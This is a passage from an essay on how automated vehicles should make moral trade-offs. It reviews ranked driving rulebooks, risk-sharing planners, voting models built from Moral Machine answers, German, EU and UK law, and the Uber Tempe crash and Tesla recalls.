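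Experts wrote the 14-rule rulebook without seeing any of these answers. It couldn't compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because it didn't rank closeness to vehicles on the left against closeness to vehicles on the right. On the rest, it matched the crowd's verdict 78.9 per cent of the time. The median individual matched it 84.1 per cent of the time, but individuals had an advantage because their own answers helped determine the verdict. The most accurate learned model discussed, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), scored 82.3 per cent.

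Some of the shortfall comes from people's disagreement with one another. On pairs that split the crowd 60–40 or more evenly, the rulebook scored 57.4 per cent, little better than a coin toss. But on pairs where more than 90 per cent of people agreed, it went against them about 13 per cent of the time. (Both figures include a small learned model that filled in when the rulebook had no answer.) I estimate from the published counts that these high-agreement pairs account for roughly a quarter of its mistakes.

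Some of those mistakes came from the strict ranking. In one pair, the first car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The correct-side rule ranked above the clearance rule, so the rulebook rated the first car better, but all 14 people who saw the pair preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest letting the planner ignore a higher rule when the violation is small enough. That would probably help, but somebody must set the threshold, which requires the weighing that a ranking was supposed to avoid.

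In other cases the ranking was an advantage. When one car hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle, 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same result, because avoiding pedestrians was its top rule. The random forest was more accurate overall, but it rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, a choice that a company would have a hard time defending.

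The scenarios had no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the weather was always sunny. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

### Changing the ranking and the wording

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer rulebook against the same answers. Engineers could rank its 19 rules in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the researchers sorted them into groups. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road. This rulebook matched the crowd's answers about 81 per cent of the time.

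When the researchers chose a separate ranking for each scenario, the figure rose to between 85 and 86 per cent. They apparently scored these rankings against the same answers they had used to choose them, so the figure would probably be lower for a new scenario. One of the rankings they changed was for a scenario in which several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking made the car change lanes to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had approached the car. This looks like the sort of variation that particularists emphasise, but Chang and colleagues suggest a rule that could handle it by distinguishing between closeness caused by the car and closeness caused by other people.

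The exact wording of a rule also mattered. One rule originally required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road, and when the researchers changed it to require only the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking changed in 69 pairs. Survey answers also change with wording, but a program's wording stays the same until somebody edits it. An inspector can also test both versions before any car uses either.

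Chang and colleagues then ran two simple driving programs through 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, while another program searched for conditions that would make them break rules. One driving program followed a set path using fixed control rules. The other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial, error and reward. The table leaves out scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists. The severity score gives more weight to higher-ranked rules, and runs from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken):

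| Scenarios | Program | Runs with at least one broken rule | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Fixed rules | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Near-accident | Fixed rules | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |

These percentages aren't crash rates, because the search was designed to find violations and some of the 19 rules are as minor as keeping to the centre of the lane. Neither program represents the best commercial software. The results show that a program made of fixed rules won't necessarily obey a rulebook, since the one tested here did slightly better than the other program in ordinary traffic but considerably worse in near-accidents. To get a car that follows the ranking, engineers have to build the ranking into its planner and then check what the car does.

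### Sharing out the risk

A planner can also work directly with the danger to each person. As Tolksdorf and colleagues explain, planners that take account of risk have usually defined it as possible harm to the car itself. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote one that estimates a separate risk for every road user on every candidate path:

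risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg. By the planner's formula, the collision changes her speed by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The planner converts such changes into harm using American crash records. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex, and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury.

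The planner first rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk. In the paper's example, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking would be too risky, however much time it would save. Among the remaining paths, the planner chooses the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and journey time. If every path exceeds the maximum risk, it scores them on risk alone.

Four further principles determine how the planner weighs risk. Three favour keeping average risk low, keeping people's risks equal, and avoiding the greatest possible harm to anyone. The fourth gives somewhat less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they have broken a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues concede, following the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, that this last principle is crude. A car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is being chased into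 the road.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a car has two paths. On path 1, the pedestrian has a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.8, and the passenger has a 0.5 per cent chance of one with harm 0.2. On path 2, the pedestrian's chance doubles and the passenger is safe:

| | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
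| Path 2 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path 2, while one that minimises the risk to the worst-off person takes path 1. Better sensors wouldn't remove this difference, because both planners already use the same numbers in the first two columns.

Geisslinger and colleagues' own principle about the worst-off person would not settle this case. It depends only on the severity of the worst possible harm, regardless of probability, and the pedestrian's possible harm is 0.8 on both paths. Their equality principle favours path 1, where the two risks differ by 0.0002, compared with 0.0016 on path 2. If average risk and equality have equal weight, the total is 0.0009 + 0.0002 = 0.0011 for path 1 and 0.0008 + 0.0016 = 0.0024 for path 2, so the car would take path 1. It would take path 2 only if average risk had more than 14 times the weight of equality.

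Equal weights can also give a result that is hard to defend. Suppose path 1 is blocked, and the only alternative to path 2 leaves the pedestrian's risk at 0.0016 and raises the passenger's to 0.0016 as well. Its total is 0.0016 + 0 = 0.0016, less than path 2's 0.0024, so the planner takes it. This makes the passenger worse off without making the pedestrian any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, engineers who notice the problem can avoid it by giving average risk more than twice the weight of equality.

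Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some based on recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

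The reduction in other people's estimated risk is encouraging but unsurprising, because the planner was designed to produce it. The simulated accidents are a better check, and in those, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. There were few accidents, so this comparison may not mean much either. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

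### From simulation to the road

Goodall's doubt now looks too strong if it means that engineers can't write moral rules a car could follow. They have written several sets, and unlike the people in the repeated surveys, a program given the same inputs and settings can apply them the same way every time. But applying the rules consistently doesn't show that their weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues gave their principles equal weight only as an example, and left the real values, including the maximum acceptable risk, for society to agree on.

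It is also hard to predict how a rule that works in simulation will work in traffic. In a simulation where other drivers don't react to the car, it can keep a gap of 40 metres indefinitely. On a busy motorway, somebody may move into the gap, and the car then has to drop back to open another one.

More realistic simulators would help, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that proving a simulator accurate is as hard as proving the driving software safe. Engineers might show that a simulator correctly predicts how often one version of the software crashes, then change the software so that once in a hundred million hours it does something odd, confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may never have had to model that reaction, so its accuracy with the old version doesn't show that it can predict these crashes. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, one would happen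 about every hundred days.

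## Votes and laws as ways to settle the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner for society to agree on. Societies usually settle such questions by voting or passing laws, neither of which requires people to agree beforehand or to give the same answer every time. Computer scientists have also proposed a kind of vote that a car could hold just before a crash.

### A vote among models of people

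Philosophers still disagree about which moral theory is right, but in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued that a car could still make ethical decisions by combining people's opinions. They used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Edmond Awad has said that the website was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. The voting system, which Awad also worked on, uses the same answers to decide what a car should do.

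The system describes each possible outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type are involved and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. It then builds a model of each voter. Every number gets a weight, and the weighted numbers add up to a score for the outcome. The software looks for the weights that best fit the voter's answers, assuming that

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ(X's score − Y's score)

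where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If the two scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. If X's score is higher by 1, she chooses X about 84 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 99.9 per cent.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance into one summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the summary weights and chooses the one with the highest score. They prove that, for models of this kind, that outcome would win under all the common voting rules. They would use the system only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

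In a test on 3,000 cases, the summary model made the same choice as a full vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when the car had two options and 95.1 per cent when it had ten. So averaging loses little, but the test can't show whether the individual models represent their voters well, because the summary model and the vote both rely on them.

The models may not capture each visitor's views accurately, because each visitor gave only about 14 answers and each model has 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 imaginary voters and 20 weights each, the learned models picked the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 88.2 per cent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. They also cite later work that improved the models by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution.

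Averaging has another effect, which matters when people waver. Suppose three voters must choose between killing a passenger and killing a pedestrian:

| Voter | Score for sparing the pedestrian, minus score for sparing the passenger | Chance of sparing the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | +1 | 84.1% |
| Jack | +1 | 84.1% |
| Kemal | −3 | 0.1% |

The average difference is −0.33, so the summary model spares the passenger. But the average chance of sparing the pedestrian is 56.1 per cent, so a full vote would spare the pedestrian. Kemal outweighs the other two in the summary model because he almost never changes his answer. Such reversals are probably rare, given the high match rate, but they are hard to justify because being certain doesn't make Kemal more likely to be right.

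### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Noothigattu and colleagues quote Vincent Conitzer and others, who hope that combining many people's moral views could produce a better system than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. The mathematics behind this hope goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

Suppose five people judge a case that has a right answer. Each is right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

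0.85⁵ + (5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15) + (10 × 0.85³ × 0.15²) = 0.4437 + 0.3915 + 0.1382 ≈ 0.973

The majority is therefore right about 97 per cent of the time, even though each of its members wavers, so on these assumptions instability does not prevent voters from finding a good rule.

Mistakes are often not independent, though. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten each person is right 90 per cent of the time, but in the tenth an irrelevant detail misleads everyone and each is right only 40 per cent of the time. Each person's average is still 85 per cent. The majority of five is right in 99.1 per cent of the ordinary cases but only 31.7 per cent of the misleading ones, or 92.4 per cent overall. A majority of a million people would do slightly worse, at 90 per cent, because it would almost always be right in the ordinary cases and almost never in the misleading ones.

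The calculation also assumes that people are better than chance at finding the right answer, but stable answers don't prove that they are. If five people share a prejudice and their answers are stable, the majority will keep making the same mistake.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Votes can also go wrong when nobody wavers or makes a mistake. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups, who rank the options for a car stuck behind a cyclist like this:

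| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A: wait | B: cross the line | C: squeeze past |
| Hurried | B: cross the line | C: squeeze past | A: wait |
| Wary of the line | C: squeeze past | A: wait | B: cross the line |

Two thirds of people prefer waiting to crossing the line, and two thirds prefer crossing the line to squeezing past. Two thirds also prefer squeezing past to waiting, although the first two results would suggest the opposite. So whichever of the three the car does, most people would prefer one of the others.

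A series of votes would hide this problem without solving it. If people first choose between waiting and crossing the line, waiting wins but then loses to squeezing past. If they first choose between crossing the line and squeezing past, crossing wins but then loses to waiting. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide how much danger the cyclist faces.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. His theorem concerns any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, whatever those rankings are. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

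- The group's ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Some voting rules avoid circles by giving up the condition about pairs. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For every two voters, one from each half, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. If u and v are removed, x gets 2 points and y gets 3, so y wins, although no voter has changed her ranking of x and y. A car using this rule might squeeze past a cyclist or wait for her depending on whether a third path it would never take was blocked.

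The summary model avoids both problems because it gives each outcome a score that doesn't depend on the other options. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't apply to the model's numerical scores. But adding up different people's scores requires a common unit, just as combining two moral theories does. The model bases that unit on how consistently each person answers, which is why Kemal had so much influence.

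Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting has a clear winner if the public votes on a single number, such as the gap a car should leave when passing a cyclist, and each person likes a gap less the further it is from her ideal. If five people's ideal gaps are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 feet, for instance, the middle value of 5 feet beats every alternative. Engineers could therefore avoid some voting cycles by asking the public to vote on one quantity at a time. That won't always work, because people's ideal gap may depend on whether the car can cross the lane line.

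### What happens to minorities

A vote with a clear winner may still be unfair to the losers. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging people's weights affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in the same group agreeing, and asked how often the smaller group gets its way when the two groups disagree.

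Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, whose direction shows how the group trades one consideration against another. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Averaging the weights produces an arrow somewhere between them, and

share of disputed cases the minority wins = (angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population, the formula gives these results:

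| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The 30 per cent minority always wins less than 30 per cent of the time. It wins even less often as the groups' views move further apart, so its members have the least influence when they disagree most with the majority.

All this assumes that people answer honestly. Suppose the majority cares only about delay and the minority only about the cyclist's comfort, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging honest answers gives (0.7, 0.3), so comfort has some effect on how the car drives. But the majority could pretend to dislike comfort and report (0.90, −0.43). The average weight on comfort would then be (0.7 × −0.43) + (0.3 × 1), which is about zero, so comfort would have almost no effect.

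Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. If the groups settle into a state where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. (When the groups are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in their views, there may be no such state, and each keeps adjusting to the other.)

Real populations don't divide into two uniform groups, and visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures and couldn't set their own weights. Few of them probably calculated how to cancel out other people's answers. The danger of such tactics would grow if people knew that real cars would follow the result, because a manufacturer or a campaign could then tell its supporters how to answer.

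Other ways of combining answers also have problems. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's incentive to lie, but with two groups the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences is fair in one sense, because a 30 per cent minority gets its way 30 per cent of the time on average. But if a company draws one person for its whole fleet, there is a 30 per cent chance that the minority decides everything.

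*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting methods meant to give groups influence over a long series of decisions in proportion to their size. On the Moral Machine data, a single model trained on everyone's combined answers behaved much like a simple count of supporters, which suggests a bias towards majority opinions.

It isn't clear that a minority's share of decisions should match its share of the population. Cyclists are a minority on most roads, but they have a stronger claim than drivers to decide how closely cars may pass them, because they're the ones who get hurt. But if 10 per cent of people wanted cars to endanger members of some ethnic group, none of the decisions should go their way. An aggregation method that uses only people's weights can't distinguish between these minorities. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with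 conflicting values need ways to argue and reconcile their differences, and that a better voting mechanism won't be enough.

### Whether popular agreement gives permission

The bioethicist John Harris rejected the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), a reply to Awad's paper in *Nature*. He said the researchers wanted to find out what public morality favours and program cars accordingly, and he denied that citizens' agreement gives anyone a moral licence to decide who lives or dies. He also thought the researchers had made reckless assumptions about what driverless cars can do.

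Harris's objection is a version of the "is–ought" problem. If most people would sacrifice an old man to save a young one, the old man could reasonably ask why he should die because of their preference. If the vote were about whether to sacrifice people of an unpopular religion, hardly anyone would think a large turnout made the sacrifice acceptable.

Noothigattu and colleagues don't claim to have found the moral truth, and they want to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time. They also admit that their choice of features is contentious, since it includes sex and profession but leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. These are good reasons to call the system a proof of concept. But before any vote takes place, somebody has to decide which features voters may consider, and a vote on the outcomes can't make that decision.

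### What German and European law forbids

Germany tried to make that decision in advance. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission. According to TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the fourteen members were philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates. They worked for ten months and published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

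In dangerous situations, protecting human life comes first, so a car should damage property rather than injure a person. According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research body, the commission's key points include a ban on distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, told TUM that the reason for the ban is that human dignity is inviolable. The ban conflicts with the preference of Moral Machine visitors for saving the young.

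The commission said that the decision in a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the specific situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World’s First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes its conclusion that such decisions cannot be "clearly standardized". The commission added that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

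This sounds like particularism, which may be true, but engineers still have to choose what the car does, even if it only brakes in its lane.

The commission's position on numbers is harder still to apply. It forbade offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these is that the programmer doesn't know who will be in the crash, so a general policy can lower everyone's risk beforehand. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of ten, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. Your chance of being hit is 50 per cent if the car chooses at random between the two, but only about 9 per cent if it always spares the group.

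The argument works only if people have similar chances of ending up on each side. Someone who nearly always cycles alone is more likely to be the lone person than one of the ten. If she is the lone person in more than half of such crashes, the policy is worse for her than a coin toss.

Germany's autonomous driving law, which came into force in July 2021, made some moral rules binding. The car needs a system for avoiding accidents that gives human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law doesn't say whether the car should hit one person to save several.

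The law addresses Goodall's example of a fallen branch. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. Because a person judges each case as it arises, nobody has to write a complete list of justified exceptions. The car can wait for approval when a branch blocks the road, but not when a child runs in front of it.

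EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, similarly bans weighing lives by personal characteristics. It also prohibits a car from putting the protection of its occupants above that of people outside. This appears to rule out Kurt Gray's compromise, in which every car would protect its own passengers.

The bans apply when a danger to human life is unavoidable, and they would do harm if engineers read them too broadly. A careful driver slows down near a child on the pavement because children are more likely to run into the road. A car that did the same would be using age to predict movement and prevent a crash, not to decide whose life matters more.

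The EU regulation also suggests, as an indication only, an overall safety target of one death per 10 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet it with one death every ten days. The target doesn't specify how the risk should be shared among passengers, cyclists and everyone else.

### The "careful and competent" driver

Great Britain has chosen a general standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. When the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a car, she must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. According to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026), the Act's aims for this statement are that authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and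 that roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

The government reached this wording after years of argument. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had proposed three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

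Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied what the public thinks of the phrase, in research for the Department for Transport that included six workshops. Participants gave it moderate support but found it ambiguous, and they accepted it more readily once they understood it meant someone better than an average driver. They tended to describe such a driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, more than by crash statistics.

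Basing the standard on people's descriptions of good driving is a sensible response to the gap between their judgement and their conduct, because it requires the car to drive as people think they should. The Department for Transport points out that average drivers include people who are distracted or drunk. The standard can still reflect people's mistaken beliefs, for example about how much room a cyclist needs.

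The department rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one that regulators could measure and partly because it might delay cars that would save lives. The argument about delay is reasonable if the cars are safer. The argument about measurement is weaker, because the department's call for evidence didn't produce a clear definition of "careful and competent" either.

It plans to fill the gap with behaviours that examiners can test: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

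CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports ten draft principles. One is explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Explainability would help anyone trying to find out why a car passed a cyclist so closely. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), which summarises a letter to Parliament's Transport Committee.

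The United Nations body UNECE has drafted a regulation on automated driving that uses almost the same standard. It would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, report on how their cars perform in service, and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026, the Department for Transport expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

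These standards can exclude bad driving without choosing between defensible ways to drive. Careful and competent drivers presumably disagree about whether to cross a double line to pass a cyclist, as the specialists in Suryana's interviews did. Here is how some of the recurring cases stand:

| Question | What a law settles | What is left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| How much room should a car leave a cyclist? | German traffic law requires at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them | Whether to leave more, and how long to wait |
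| May the car break a traffic rule to get past an obstacle? | In Germany it must stop and ask its supervisor | Which manoeuvres it proposes |
| May it spare a child over an adult because of age? | Germany and the EU forbid it | What it does instead |
| May it put its passengers first? | The EU forbids ranking people outside the car below them | How to trade a small risk to one against a larger risk to the other |
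| Should it hit one person to save several? | German law gives no clear answer | Nearly everything |

The most important gap in these laws is probably how cars should trade off small risks, because they do so on every drive. A manufacturer that gives the passenger's delay slightly more weight may comply with all these laws and still expose cyclists to more danger than a competitor. Regulators could ask companies to publish such weights, or could measure how closely their cars pass cyclists, without prescribing a value.

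### What a fair procedure can justify

Rawls distinguished two kinds of fair procedure, and the difference helps show what votes and laws can achieve. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, so even a scrupulously fair trial can convict an innocent person. In a fair bet among willing gamblers, there is no correct result apart from the one the bet produces, so whatever distribution results is fair.

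Some questions about cars resemble the trial because they have a right answer that doesn't depend on the procedure used to reach it. Whether it's acceptable to run over a woman because she is old doesn't depend on how many people voted for it, and a law that permitted it would be unjust even if a legislature passed it properly. A fair procedure can still provide evidence of the right answer under the conditions in Condorcet's calculation.

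Some moral questions may have no exact answer, such as whether a cyclist's comfort is worth eight seconds of a passenger's time or nine. If every value in some range is defensible, a fair decision can make one of them the right value to use, because everyone then has the same rule and can plan around it. Similarly, driving on the left is right in Britain only because Britain has settled on it.

On some questions, people reasonably disagree and at least some of them must be wrong. Whether cars should count lives in a collision dilemma is probably one such question. A fair procedure makes the answer legitimate, which means that people who think it is wrong still have good reason to accept it while they try to change it. A citizen who voted against a 30 mph limit shouldn't drive at 40 in protest, and a company that disagrees with a rule about passing distance shouldn't quietly program a smaller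 one.

A vote or law can settle the rules legitimately only if the people who bear the risk have a real say. A vote among car buyers would leave out pedestrians, and even a national election leaves out children. The rule's makers must be willing to revise it when evidence shows they were wrong about the facts. There must also be some things that no majority can authorise. The German ban on choosing victims by age or sex was meant to set such a limit.

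Lawmakers who speed can meet all these conditions, though their bad habits become a problem for legitimacy if they exempt themselves from the rules or let manufacturers hide what the cars do.

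## What vehicles on public roads have done

Manufacturers in the United States can't easily hide everything their cars do, because federal agencies publish crash investigations and the companies' recall reports. These records often show whether a person programmed the behaviour that went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and investigates defects. A recall of driving software is usually just an update sent to the cars.

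### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed her. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

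| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
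| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts her about 50 metres ahead when the software first classified her as a bicycle. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its braking limits.

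When the software finally predicted a collision, a rule that Uber called action suppression stopped the car from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. After that second, if even the hardest permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

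If the car had braked at its permitted maximum for the whole 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. An engineer could easily mistake this limit for a comfort setting.

According to the NTSB's final account, the software didn't assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk a goal, such as reaching the other side, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This qualifies an earlier finding by the investigators, quoted in Fortune (2019), that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the missing goal can't explain the crash by itself. Leaving out the goal was still a mistake, because engineers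 who expect people to cross only at crosswalks are treating a rule about how pedestrians should behave as a forecast of what they will do.

Uber's engineers wrote the delay and the rule against hard braking into the software, but the misclassifications were unintended. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing, and noted that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking system. Uber later made that system available again, changed its software to keep a person's tracking history when their classification changed, and let the car brake as hard as permitted to reduce the force of a crash.

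### A rolling stop that Tesla wrote on purpose

Uber's engineers surely didn't want their rules to have this effect. Tesla's "rolling stop" function did exactly what its authors intended. Tesla released it in October 2020 as part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that requires a human to supervise it. According to the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop without stopping if it met seven conditions:

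- The function was on in the driver's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The rule copied a common human violation but added checks that a hurried driver might skip. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed, although one could defend the rule on the grounds that stopping has no safety benefit if nobody is there. At 5.6 mph, the car would travel 2.5 metres every second.

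Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the "rolling stop" function, and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it on 53,822 cars. It knew of no crashes that the function had caused. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, although Tesla decided on it only after those meetings. Because people had written down the function's conditions, the regulator could discuss them one by one and Tesla could remove the whole function with an update.

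A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling 362,758 cars because the same driver-assistance system might, among other things, drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or break speed limits. So disabling the written rule apparently hadn't been enough to make the cars stop properly every time.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self Driving system broke traffic laws in ways a supervising driver might not be able to prevent. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

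Many of the reports concerned red lights. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas seem to have stopped first. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In other reports, cars moved into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight on from turn-only lanes.

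By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, some of which may describe the same events. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including how the software had perceived the signals and what it had planned to do. The answers should help to distinguish perception failures, in which a car mistakes a red light for a green one, from problems with the car's rules or with what it has learned, in which it correctly identifies the red light but plans to drive through it.

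Complaints don't prove what the vehicles did, and the documents that opened the investigation don't establish whether anyone programmed the behaviour. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* mentioned the investigation but still reported no outcome.

That article mainly concerns Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that the taxis speed near schools while children are arriving or leaving. The agency opened a file on 9 October 2026 covering about 1,000 cars. The evidence was thin, with four reported incidents and no crashes. According to UA.News, the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

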